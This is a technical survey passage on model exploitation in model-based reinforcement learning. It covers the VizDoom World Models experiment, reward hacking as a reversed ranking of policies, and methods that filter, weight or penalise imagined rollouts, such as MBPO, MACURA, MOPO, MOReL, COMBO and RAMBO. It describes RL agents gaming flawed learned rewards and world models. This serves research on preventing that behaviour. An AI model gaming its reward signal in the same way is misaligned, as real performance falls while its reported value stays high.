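Suppose an agent stays in one state and chooses among four actions at each step. The true reward for each action is 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ every policy is worth 10. The reward predictor outputs 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 for the four actions. Its average error is zero, and a critic trained on rollouts of a random policy learns the correct value. The actor then starts to favour the fourth action and divides its remaining choices evenly among the other three.

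| How often the actor picks the fourth action | Average predicted reward | Value the critic learns | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 11.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.26 | 12.6 | 10 |
| 100% | 1.30 | 13.0 | 10 |

The predictions are the same in every row, but the actor has stopped choosing the actions with low predictions, so these no longer balance the high ones. The effect grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest one is on average 0.56 standard deviations above zero with two actions, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred.

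The zero-mean reward noise that Timor and colleagues studied doesn't have this effect because it changes from rollout to rollout, so the actor can't keep returning to the same error.

The agent loses no real reward in this example, since all four actions are equally good. If the fourth action really gave 0.8, the actor would still choose it, and the real return would fall to 8 while the critic's value stayed at 13.

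Errors in predicted states have the same effect. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes how a policy can learn to produce unfamiliar states and actions for which the model predicts better next states than would occur in the environment. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, call this a form of overfitting that regularisation and validation data can't prevent on their own. Those methods help a model on states similar to its training data, but policy training leads away from such states.

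### The VizDoom experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration of model exploitation in VizDoom, a research platform that uses the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task.

The world model learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network predicted the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each step it survived, so the imagined score depended only on when the model predicted death. A linear controller with 1,088 parameters then trained only inside the model.

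In early attempts, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from shooting at all during some rollouts. It could also make a fireball vanish as it began to form by moving in a certain way. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the recurrent network's hidden state as input, which gave it access to the simulated game's internal memory. Dreamer's actor also receives its world model's memory, as part of the latent state.

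To make such tricks harder, they changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples its next state. The table shows average scores ± standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

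At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived more than ten times as long in the model as in the game, where it did no better than a random policy (210 ± 108). At 0.10, the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did, because the model always sampled outcomes without fireballs. The gap at 0.10 therefore arose because the model was too easy for every policy, not because the controller found a rare mistake. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller achieved its best real score. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a setting to tune, but choosing it by real scores requires real experience.

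The experiment trained its controller without a critic, using an evolutionary method called CMA-ES that used only the total score of each rollout. A policy can therefore exploit a model's mistakes even when there is no value function. A critic trained on the same rollouts would have learned from the same false survival times. At the lowest temperature, the policy survived 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real environment. With $\gamma = 0.997$, these are worth about 333 and 147, so the critic's value at the start of an episode would have been more than twice the real one.

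### When new data correct the model

An online agent can correct such errors by acting on them. In the example with four actions, it takes the fourth action and receives 1 instead of the predicted 1.3. Training on these transitions lowers the prediction to 1, and the actor switches to the third action, whose prediction is corrected in the same way. The predictions are now 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, and the critic's value settles at the correct 10. The two low predictions stay wrong because the agent doesn't try actions that it predicts are worse. If the first action gave 1.5, the agent would miss it, just as Sutton's agent missed the shortcut.

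*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes this loop as effective in practice, with the agent collecting more real data and retraining the model whenever a policy exploits it. New data correct the errors that the last policy exploited, but the next policy can exploit others before the next update. Kurutach and colleagues collected 3,000 real steps per round in most tasks, refitted the model, and trained the policy in it until the predicted return stopped improving. They used the true reward function, so the model could only be wrong about states. When the model was a single network, the predicted return on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, rose during policy training while the real return fell.

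Kurutach and colleagues reduced the problem by training several networks and picking one at random for each imagined step, so that the policy couldn't rely on the errors of any one of them. They also tested a rule that stopped policy training according to the real return, which an agent normally couldn't measure so often. This rule was not the best, and they explain that it was too cautious to allow enough exploration, so the model learned from poorer data. Some exploitation can therefore help an online agent, because it leads the agent to places where the model is wrong.

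Imagined rollouts can show success where the real attempt failed, as *WoVR* describes, and training on them rewards the policy for actions that fail in reality. *Rollback* (2026) refitted a world model on the policy's own real-robot episodes, then used it to replay the actions from eight failed attempts to extract a block, five times each. The reward model detected no success in any of the 40 replays. But the world model had been trained on these same eight episodes, and the replays used only recorded actions, so the test can't show whether a policy that continued to train in the model would find new false successes.

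An offline agent collects no new data, so the prediction for the fourth action stays at 1.3 however long the agent trains. Online agents have the same problem with hallucinated states because they can't visit them.

An online agent can also fail to correct its values if its new data come from a different policy than the one its critic evaluates. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in TD-MPC2, an agent that trains a critic for one policy but chooses its real actions by planning a few steps ahead with a model. The planner often avoids states that the policy would visit, so the agent never discovers that the critic overestimates them. Lin and colleagues compared the critic's values with the policy's real discounted returns over 100 episodes, using three seeds. The error was 15% on a standing task with a one-legged robot, 231% on a trotting task with a simulated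 dog, and 2,159% on a running task with a humanoid that has 61 action dimensions. TD-MPC2's critic learns from stored real rewards, so these errors don't come from imagined rewards.

When new data are unavailable, people might be able to correct the model directly. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing them pairs of imagined rollouts and asking which is more physically realistic. It warns against asking which is more successful, since people might then prefer a rollout that reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall. The method takes most of its examples from places where several copies of the model disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for uniformly chosen examples.

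These results are preliminary. The labels came from a program that knew the true transitions, not from people, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty instead of training a policy to exploit the repaired model. Preferences also contain much less information than transitions. A model trained from scratch needed about a million preference labels to match one trained on 1,000 real transitions.

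### Imagined returns that are too low

Exploitation doesn't always make imagined returns too high overall. Janner and colleagues compared a trained MBPO policy's returns in the model and in the real environment. On Hopper the two were highly correlated, and across all their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. They conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if its training rollouts are short enough.

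The underestimation alone doesn't rule out exploitation, though. If every prediction in the example with four actions were 0.5 lower, the actor would still choose the fourth action, and the critic would learn a value of 8, below the real value of 10. Selection makes the error more positive than it would be for a random policy, but if the model's predictions are low enough, the learned values are still too low, as in MBPO's failures in the Control Suite. The correlation on Hopper is better evidence because it helps show whether policies that improve in the model also improve in reality.

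### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its definition on this ranking. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the transition model $T$, with the reward function fixed. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

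If $T$ is the real environment and $T'$ the learned model, an agent that trusts the model prefers the worse policy.

In one of the paper's examples, a state gives a reward of 1 on every step. Action A keeps the agent there, while action B has a 1% chance of moving it permanently to a state without rewards. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value of always choosing A is 10 and that of always choosing B is about 9.17, but the model reverses these values. An actor trained in this model chooses B and loses 0.83. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same error loses it about 50 out of a possible 100.

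The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable. Its main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning one where any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Under these conditions, every pair of models is exploitable unless all policies have the same value in at least one of the models, or both models rank all policies identically.

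The proof considers small changes to a policy. If the return rises fastest in different directions in the two models, some change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. Small steps forwards and backwards along that change give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If the directions agree throughout the open set, the proof shows that the models rank all policies identically.

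The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Models with different rankings must, by definition, rank some pair of policies differently. The theorem adds that they must rank at least one pair in opposite orders, rather than differing only in which policies are tied. It doesn't show how much real reward a reversal loses. The result applies even to the set of nearly optimal policies, but if all policies in a set are within 0.1 of the best real return, no reversal among them can lose more than 0.1.

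The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. The policy with the highest return in the model may still be the best in the environment, even if the model ranks two other policies wrongly. The theorem compares exact returns, so it doesn't cover errors that a critic adds through bootstrapping.

### The relation to reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking the same way in 2022, except that the two rankings come from different reward functions in one environment. The earlier example with four actions is reward hacking if the fourth action really gives 0.8, because then only the reward predictor is wrong. The example with actions A and B is model exploitation. DreamerV3 learns both rewards and transitions, so both failures can affect its critic.

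*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the inevitability of both from its main theorem, and shows that every case of model exploitation has a corresponding case of reward hacking. Suppose the environment ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$ and the model reverses them. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ in the real environment. The new reward function

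$$R'(s,a) = F^{\pi'}(s,a) - F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

rewards whatever $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$, so it ranks $\pi'$ higher, while the original reward function ranks $\pi$ higher. The link is mostly formal, since the same construction works for any two policies with different real returns and makes no use of the model's particular mistake.

The converse fails. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for action A and another gives 1 for action B, whatever the state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, while always choosing B is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. The two functions rank these policies in opposite orders, which is reward hacking, but no wrong transition model can reverse the ranking because the rewards don't depend on the state.

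Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies also affects reward functions and transition models differently. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any reward function has an imperfect substitute that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. The 2026 paper shows that transition models have no such guarantee. In its counterexample, one policy earns the reward on every step, another earns it in only one of two states, and a third never earns it. Every transition model ranks the three policies in that order, so none can produce a different ranking or be exploited. The paper leaves open which conditions would provide a guarantee for transition models.

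### The safe horizon

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines $\varepsilon$-exploitation, which requires both inequalities to hold by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

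$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma, which limits how far each policy's return can differ between the two models. If one policy is better than another by more than $\varepsilon$ in one model and worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the other, at least one of their returns must differ by more than $\varepsilon$ between the models, which can't happen when the limit is $\varepsilon$ or less. The example with actions A and B reaches the limit exactly, so any longer horizon is unsafe for some pair of models with the same $\delta$.

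The table shows how accurate a model must be to rule out reversals larger than 10% of the highest possible value.

| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | Tolerated reversal $\varepsilon$ | Largest safe $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 0.11% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 33.3 | 0.033% |

At DreamerV3's discount factor, the model could misplace at most about one part in 3,000 of the probability after any action in any state.

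Failing to meet the condition doesn't mean a large reversal exists. The paper compares the guarantee with actual reversals in a small environment with three states and $\gamma = 0.9$, using policies whose action probabilities are the same in every state. For one model with $\delta = 0.81$, the guarantee rules out only reversals above 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. For another with $\delta = 0.64$, the figures were 8.52 and 4.35. The largest reversal was thus more than six times as large for the model with the smaller transition error.

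## Shortening, weighting and filtering imagined rollouts

Even a model with large errors is usually accurate in some parts of the environment. An agent can therefore keep its model and critic and choose more carefully which imagined transitions the critic learns from. It can change the length of its rollouts, give doubtful predictions less weight, or discard them. This choice is difficult because the transitions furthest from real experience, which a replay buffer can't supply, are also the most likely to be wrong.

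### Planning shape

Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, tested rollout length on six Atari games. Their DQN-based agent took 100 imagined steps for every real one and stored each as a separate transition in its replay buffer. They varied how the 100 steps were divided into rollouts, which they call the planning shape. In the 100×1 shape, the agent takes one step from each of 100 recent real states. In the 10×10 shape, it takes ten steps from each of ten real states, so 90 of the 100 transitions start in imagined states. The number of updates is the same for every shape.

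At first the model was a copy of the game emulator, so its predictions contained no errors. Each agent trained on 100,000 real frames, with 30 runs per setting. In every game except Seaquest, the 100×1 shape did little better than model-free DQN with the same number of updates. This fits van Hasselt and colleagues' argument for replay, since a single step from a stored state rarely reaches a new state. Longer rollouts did better than 100×1 in every game and came close to the scores of a DQN agent trained on 100 times as many real frames.

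Palenicek and colleagues found much smaller gains from long rollouts in a simulator than Holland and colleagues did. Palenicek's group used the rollouts only to compute targets for real states, while Holland's group also trained the critic on the imagined states.

They then replaced the emulator with a neural network that had learned to predict frames and rewards from the play of a trained agent. The network's errors grew along each rollout, and medium lengths worked best in most games. In Asterix, performance peaked at 10×10 and fell with shorter or longer rollouts. In Space Invaders, the model did especially badly because it had trouble predicting bullets. A bullet covers few pixels, so missing it barely changes the training loss, but the agent can't score without bullets.

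When the agent learned its model during training, scores were generally lower. Rollouts longer than one step were still best in every game except Space Invaders. In Asterix, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, the agent consistently beat DQN given extra updates. The best rollout length depended on the game and the model, so a fixed schedule like MBPO's needs tuning for each task. Such a schedule also uses the same length from every starting state, although the model may be less accurate near some states than others.

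### Weighting targets by predicted variance

Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, rely on the model more in states where it is more accurate, which they call selective planning. They distinguish model errors caused by too little training data, which more experience can fix, from errors that remain with any amount of data because the network is too small to represent the dynamics.

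Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal a lack of data, but if all the networks are too small, more data can make them agree on a wrong prediction. Abbas and colleagues showed this by fitting networks to a curve made of a straight line and two sine waves. The smaller networks missed parts of the curve, and the spread of their predictions didn't show where.

A network that predicts its own variance did reveal it. For an input $x$ with correct output $y$, such a network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and its loss is

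$$L = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x).$$

Suppose the network can't reduce its squared error below 4 at some input. A predicted variance of 1 then gives a loss of 2, while a variance of 4 gives about 1.19, the lowest possible. Training therefore raises the variance to match the error the network can't remove.

Abbas and colleagues applied this to model-based value expansion. A target that uses $h$ steps gets the weight

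$$w_h = \frac{\exp(-\sigma^2_{1:h}/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{H} \exp(-\sigma^2_{1:i}/\tau)},$$

where $\sigma^2_{1:h}$ is the predicted variance added up over those steps and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights respond to it. With $\tau = 0.1$ and sums of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.4 after one, two and three steps, the weights are 68%, 30.5% and 1.5%. A longer target never gets more weight than a shorter one, because the sum can't fall. STEVE also weights targets of different lengths, but by the disagreement among its networks.

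The test task was Acrobot, in which a simulated gymnast swings on a high bar, and the reward function was known. The models had one hidden layer of 4, 16, 64 or 128 units. Without the weights, value expansion helped with the two larger models and severely damaged learning with the two smaller ones. With the weights, the agent learned faster than DQN at all four model sizes, averaged over 30 runs. Changing only the model's loss function didn't prevent the damage, so the improvement came from the weights.

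Abbas and colleagues also tried weights based on the variance of an ensemble. With 4-unit models, the agent did about as well early in training, but its performance later collapsed, presumably because the networks had converged on similar wrong predictions. Throughout training, ensemble variance and learned variance combined tracked the model's true error better than either alone.

In a dice game, even a perfect model has to predict a high variance, so a rule based on learned variance would shift weight to short targets even though there is no model error to avoid. Acrobot doesn't expose this weakness because its transitions aren't random.

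### Stopping where the networks disagree

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, a version of MBPO that sets the length of each rollout separately. For each transition, MACURA compares the predictions of every pair of networks in the ensemble and averages the differences. If the average reaches a threshold, it discards the transition and stops the rollout.

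The threshold adapts during training. In each round, MACURA finds the 95th percentile of disagreement after the first imagined step. It averages these percentiles over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a factor $\xi$, which the designer tunes for each task. Since rollouts start from real states, disagreement after the first step indicates how much is normal close to real data. Small errors can still add up, so MACURA limits every rollout to 10 steps.

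On MuJoCo tasks, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO, especially on Ant and Humanoid, and its final scores often exceeded those of Soft Actor-Critic. The stopping rule doesn't account for the whole gain. In this comparison, MACURA also explored by adding correlated noise to its actions in the real environment, while MBPO acted without noise. Removing the noise substantially lowered MACURA's performance on Humanoid. Replacing its stopping rule with an earlier one that ranks transitions by uncertainty also substantially lowered performance on that task, which is better evidence that the rule itself helps.

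A later method, Infoprop, also changes how the rollout continues. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) point out that picking a network at random for each step adds the networks' disagreement to the environment's own randomness. If the environment's randomness gives the next state a variance of 1 and the networks' mean predictions have a variance of 3, the sampled states have a variance of 4.

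Infoprop treats each sample as a noisy measurement of the real next state. In this example, it moves the sample three quarters of the way back to the ensemble's mean, which reduces the variance to 0.25. It then adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.75, so the total is 1, as in the environment. The fresh noise represents the uncertainty that remains about the real next state, given the sample. Infoprop measures this uncertainty as entropy and ends the rollout when the entropy of one step, or the total so far, exceeds a limit. Frauenknecht and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for Dyna-style methods on common MuJoCo tasks, with substantially longer rollouts.

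### Discarding individual transitions

If a rollout passes through an unfamiliar state and then returns to familiar ones, stopping it early loses usable data. In *When to Trust Your Data*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) instead let each rollout finish, then drop any transition whose starting state is further than a threshold from every state in the real replay buffer. This filter can remove a transition from the middle of a rollout and keep later ones.

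One version of the filter uses a fixed threshold. The other keeps only the first step of each rollout at the start of training and every step by the end. With ten-step rollouts, the second version would drop 90% of the imagined data at first and 45% halfway through training.

Li and colleagues added the filter to MBPO and lengthened the rollouts. Over ten runs on InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, the agent needed fewer real steps than standard MBPO, even with a single model instead of the ensemble. It also finished with higher rewards on Walker2D and HalfCheetah, but they ran each of these tasks only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

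They argue theoretically that an imagined transition close to a real one changes the critic's weights in nearly the same way. By this standard, the ideal imagined transition would exactly copy a stored one, which the agent could replay instead. Holland and colleagues' results suggest that imagination helps most when it produces transitions that differ from the stored ones.

Distance also doesn't show whether the transition is possible, because the model might predict a jump between two states that both exist but are far apart. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a separate network, the evaluator, to estimate how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. If the agent is unlikely to reach the predicted next state in one step, Dyna skips the update.

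The evaluator learns from real transitions. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, its estimate of the distance from $s$ to a target state $g$ shifts towards one plus its estimate of the distance from $s'$ to $g$. The distance from $s'$ counts as zero if $s'$ is the target, and as infinite if the episode ends there without reaching it. If the agent can never reach $g$, the estimate keeps rising. About a quarter of the training targets are states the model generated, because an evaluator trained only on states from real experience can misjudge impossible ones.

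Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator in a grid world where the agent must find a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. The agent can't drop either item. If the model predicts that the sword disappears, the resulting state may well be in the replay buffer from an earlier episode, so a distance filter would accept it. But the evaluator can learn that the agent can't reach that state from its current one. Over 20 runs, rejecting such transitions brought Dyna's action values closer to the optimal ones and significantly improved its performance.

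Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, added the evaluator to DreamerV2. Latent states rarely repeat exactly, so Zhao decides whether two count as the same by comparing the part of each that serves as memory and their predicted values, rewards and discounts. The agent rejects an imagined state if it is unlikely to follow from the previous one, or if the agent can't reach it from the real state where the rollout began.

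Rejecting a state shortens the lambda-returns before it. If the agent rejects state 4 of a rollout, the critic makes no update at state 3, because the target there would depend on state 4. The targets for states 0 to 2 bootstrap from state 3 at the latest. The targets from state 4 onwards do not change, although a further check can exclude unreachable states from updates.

Zhao has not reproduced the grid-world success with a Dreamer agent. In preliminary tests of DreamerV2 on Atari games with 100,000 interactions, the gain was negligible. He suspects that DreamerV2's latent states change too much early in training for the evaluator to keep up, but he lacked the computing resources for longer runs.

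### Confident errors

These rules can remove an error only if something marks it as suspect. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume in MACURA that each network is large enough to represent the dynamics, so that agreement between networks implies accuracy. For Infoprop, they assume the model has negligible bias wherever the agent uses it. The small networks in Acrobot violate both assumptions.

Larger networks can also share an error if they share a flaw in training. In an ensemble of the Space Invaders models, all the members would probably predict frames without bullets. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found a similar problem on humanoid-stand, where methods that filter MBPO's data failed until the pair repaired the model's training. The filter keeps transitions that contain an error shared by the whole ensemble, so the actor can still exploit that error.

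The rules also don't measure the error in the value. The analyses by Abbas, Li and MACURA's developers all assume a known reward function, and disagreement about the next state can't reveal a wrong reward. It also doesn't indicate how much an error in the state affects the return. For two networks with the same predicted variance $\sigma^2$ and means that differ by $\delta$, MACURA's measure of disagreement is $\delta^2/8\sigma^2$. If their mean predictions of a joint angle differ by 0.001, the measure is 12.5 when the predicted standard deviation is 0.0001 but 0.00125 when it is 0.01. The measure would be the same whether the angle determined the whole return or had no effect on it.

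### The cost of strict filtering

A threshold that is too strict can harm learning. On Humanoid, learning became unstable when Frauenknecht and colleagues set MACURA's factor $\xi$ too high, as they expected, but also when they set it so low that the threshold was too strict. They suspect that the remaining data in the second case covered too few states, so the critics overfitted to them. Stricter stopping also lowered offline scores in Ni and colleagues' tests.

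Filtering can also leave state values untrained, the problem Sims and colleagues found at the ends of short rollouts. Li and colleagues' filter checks where a transition starts but not where it ends, so it can keep a transition into an unfamiliar state and drop every transition out of it. That state's value then goes untrained even if the original rollout continued past it.

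## Pessimistic rewards and pessimistic values

Filtering controls which transitions the critic learns from, but it does not train the critic to lower its values in the regions it excludes. In offline training, no new data will reveal that a value is too high, so many methods deliberately lower predicted rewards or values where there is little supporting data. This approach is called pessimism or conservatism.

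Suppose a model predicts a reward of 1 per step forever in an unfamiliar region. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the critic learns a value of 10. If the agent subtracts a penalty of 0.5 from each reward, the value falls to 5, whether or not the prediction was right.

| Real reward per step | Real value | Error without penalty | Error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | +5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | +10 | +5 |

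The penalty is meant to change what the actor chooses, and it makes the value accurate only if the real reward is 0.5. If a familiar alternative gives a reward of 0.8 per step and is worth 8, the penalty switches the actor's preference from the unfamiliar region to that alternative. The agent gains 8 from this switch if the unfamiliar region's real reward is 0 per step, and loses 2 if it is 1.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

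In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) adapt MBPO to offline learning by training the actor and critic on

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This is the reverse of the bonus in Sutton's Dyna-Q+, which is useful online because the agent can go and check.

With the right $u$ and $\lambda$, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. A policy's return in the model differs from its real return only because some imagined steps lead to states that are worth more or less than the real next states. No value can be larger in size than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. So if $u$ is never smaller than the distance between the predicted and true distributions of next states, and $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the penalty is at least as large as any inflation the error can cause. For every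 policy $\pi$,

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \tilde{\eta}[\pi],$$

where $\eta$ is the real return and $\tilde{\eta}$ the return in the model with penalised rewards. The policy $\hat{\pi}$ that maximises $\tilde{\eta}$ also satisfies

$$\eta[\hat{\pi}] \ge \eta[\pi] - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

for every $\pi$, where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of $u$ along the imagined rollouts of $\pi$. The model should be fairly accurate for the policy that collected the data, so the learned policy should do at least about as well as that one.

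The theoretical $\lambda$ is very large. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 99, so a distance of only 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, nearly the largest possible reward. Neural networks also don't provide a $u$ that is guaranteed to be at least as large as the error. Yu and colleagues instead use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts and let the user choose $\lambda$. They acknowledge that this $u$ has no guarantee. Like other measures based on predicted variance, it penalises outcomes that are merely random.

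MBPO, which has no penalty, serves as a control. MOPO scored higher on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets. It also did better on two tasks where Yu and colleagues replaced the recorded rewards with rewards for different behaviour. In one, the data came from a HalfCheetah learning to run, but the new rewards favoured jumping. MOPO scored 4,017 and MBPO 2,971, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rewards. In the other, a four-legged Ant had to run at an angle. MOPO scored 2,531 and MBPO 14. The penalty therefore didn't confine the agent to the behaviour in the data.

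### Ending uncertain rollouts in a bad state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four dynamics networks and uses them to divide state-action pairs into known and unknown. A state-action pair is unknown if any two of the networks' predictions for it are further apart than a threshold. Unknown pairs lead to HALT, an artificial state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of $-\kappa$ on every step.

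With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, HALT has a value of −10. An unknown step with a reward of 1 is therefore worth $1 - 0.9 \times 10 = -8$. If MOPO subtracted 0.5 on that step and the agent then returned to familiar states that give a reward of 1 per step, the same step would be worth 9.5. MOPO's agent can therefore cross a small gap in the data, which Yu and colleagues consider a potential advantage of their softer penalty.

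Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this pessimistic model can exceed its real return only because of errors in the starting states and in the known region. It can fall much further below. If $T$ is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment, the bound allows a shortfall of up to

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right]$$

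in addition to those errors. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 73 for a policy that gets there after 100 steps, but only 1.3 after 500.

In the MOReL experiments, the return in the pessimistic model closely tracked the real return and never substantially exceeded it. Without the unknown region, the real return on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d often deteriorated after a few hundred policy updates. But *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that MOReL's released code contains no HALT state, appears to use a fixed reward function instead of a learned one, and applies a penalty that differs significantly from the published one. The results may therefore not test the published algorithm exactly.

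*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in an absorbing state but gives that state a reward of zero. Whether this is pessimistic depends on the task. If every step has a reward of −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, continuing forever is worth −10, so maximizing value would favor the absorbing state, which is worth 0.

### Lowering the critic's values directly

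Both MOPO and MOReL need an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, avoid this by adding a term to the critic's loss:

$$\beta \left( \mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q(s,a)] \right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[ (Q(s,a) - y)^2 \right].$$

Here $y$ is the usual one-step target. The new term lowers values on imagined state-action pairs and raises them on recorded ones. If the critic keeps its values in a table, each update gives

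$$Q(s,a) = y - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)},$$

where $\rho$ is the pair's share of the imagined data, $d$ its share of the dataset, and $d_f$ its share of the mixture the critic trains on.

Suppose the mixture is half dataset and half imagined data. A pair that makes up 3% of the imagined data and 1% of the dataset makes up 2% of the mixture, so COMBO lowers its value by $\beta$. If the shares are reversed, COMBO raises the value by $\beta$. If the pair never occurs in the dataset, COMBO lowers its value by $2\beta$. COMBO therefore penalises pairs that are more common in the imagined data than in the dataset, whether or not the model predicts them correctly.

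The guarantee also covers only the average estimated value over the starting states. If $\beta$ is large enough, this average is no higher than the real one, but the estimates for individual states may still be too high.

On the HalfCheetah jumping task, COMBO scored 5,309, compared with MOPO's 4,017 and MOReL's 3,229. When a robot arm had to close a door using data from policies trained to open it, COMBO succeeded in 98.3% of attempts, MOPO in 65.8% and MOReL in 42.9%. Yu and colleagues suggest that unreliable uncertainty estimates explain the difference, because MOPO's estimates predicted the model's true error poorly on the jumping and angled-running tasks. This is plausible because COMBO largely follows MOPO's implementation, but they didn't test MOPO with a better estimate.

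### Pessimistic models and Bellman targets

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, make the model itself pessimistic. The actor and the model play a game:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\hat{T} \in \mathcal{M}} V^\pi_{\hat{T}} .$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains models that stay close to the model that best fits the dataset on the recorded transitions, but can differ from it freely elsewhere. If the real environment belongs to $\mathcal{M}$, the value in the worst of these models can't exceed the real value.

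RAMBO approximates this game by alternating between improving the policy and changing the model so that the policy's value falls. Suppose an action absent from the data gives a reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to states worth 10 and 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the action is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 7.3$. Model training makes the better state less likely, and if it moves all the probability to the worse one, the value falls to 4.6. The model also predicts rewards, so training can lower those too. RAMBO needs no uncertainty estimate, but it relies on the critic to rank outcomes, so a critic that ranked the two states wrongly would make the model shift probability toward the better one.

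*Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun et al., 2023) introduced MOBILE, which measures uncertainty in the critic's target instead of in the next state. It computes a target from each network's prediction and subtracts a larger penalty the more these targets disagree. Suppose three networks predict different joint angles. If the resulting targets are 9.9, 10 and 10.1, their standard deviation is only 0.08, but if they are 4, 10 and 16, it is 4.9. The penalty depends on how much the networks' disagreement affects value, which MACURA's stopping rule does not take into account.

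Sun and colleagues report that their measure is much closer to the true error in the Bellman target than earlier measures, including MOPO's. It relies on the critic, so it can't detect a difference between two states if the critic wrongly gives them the same value. With a perfect model, the targets agree and the penalty disappears, which leaves the critic vulnerable to the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues describe.

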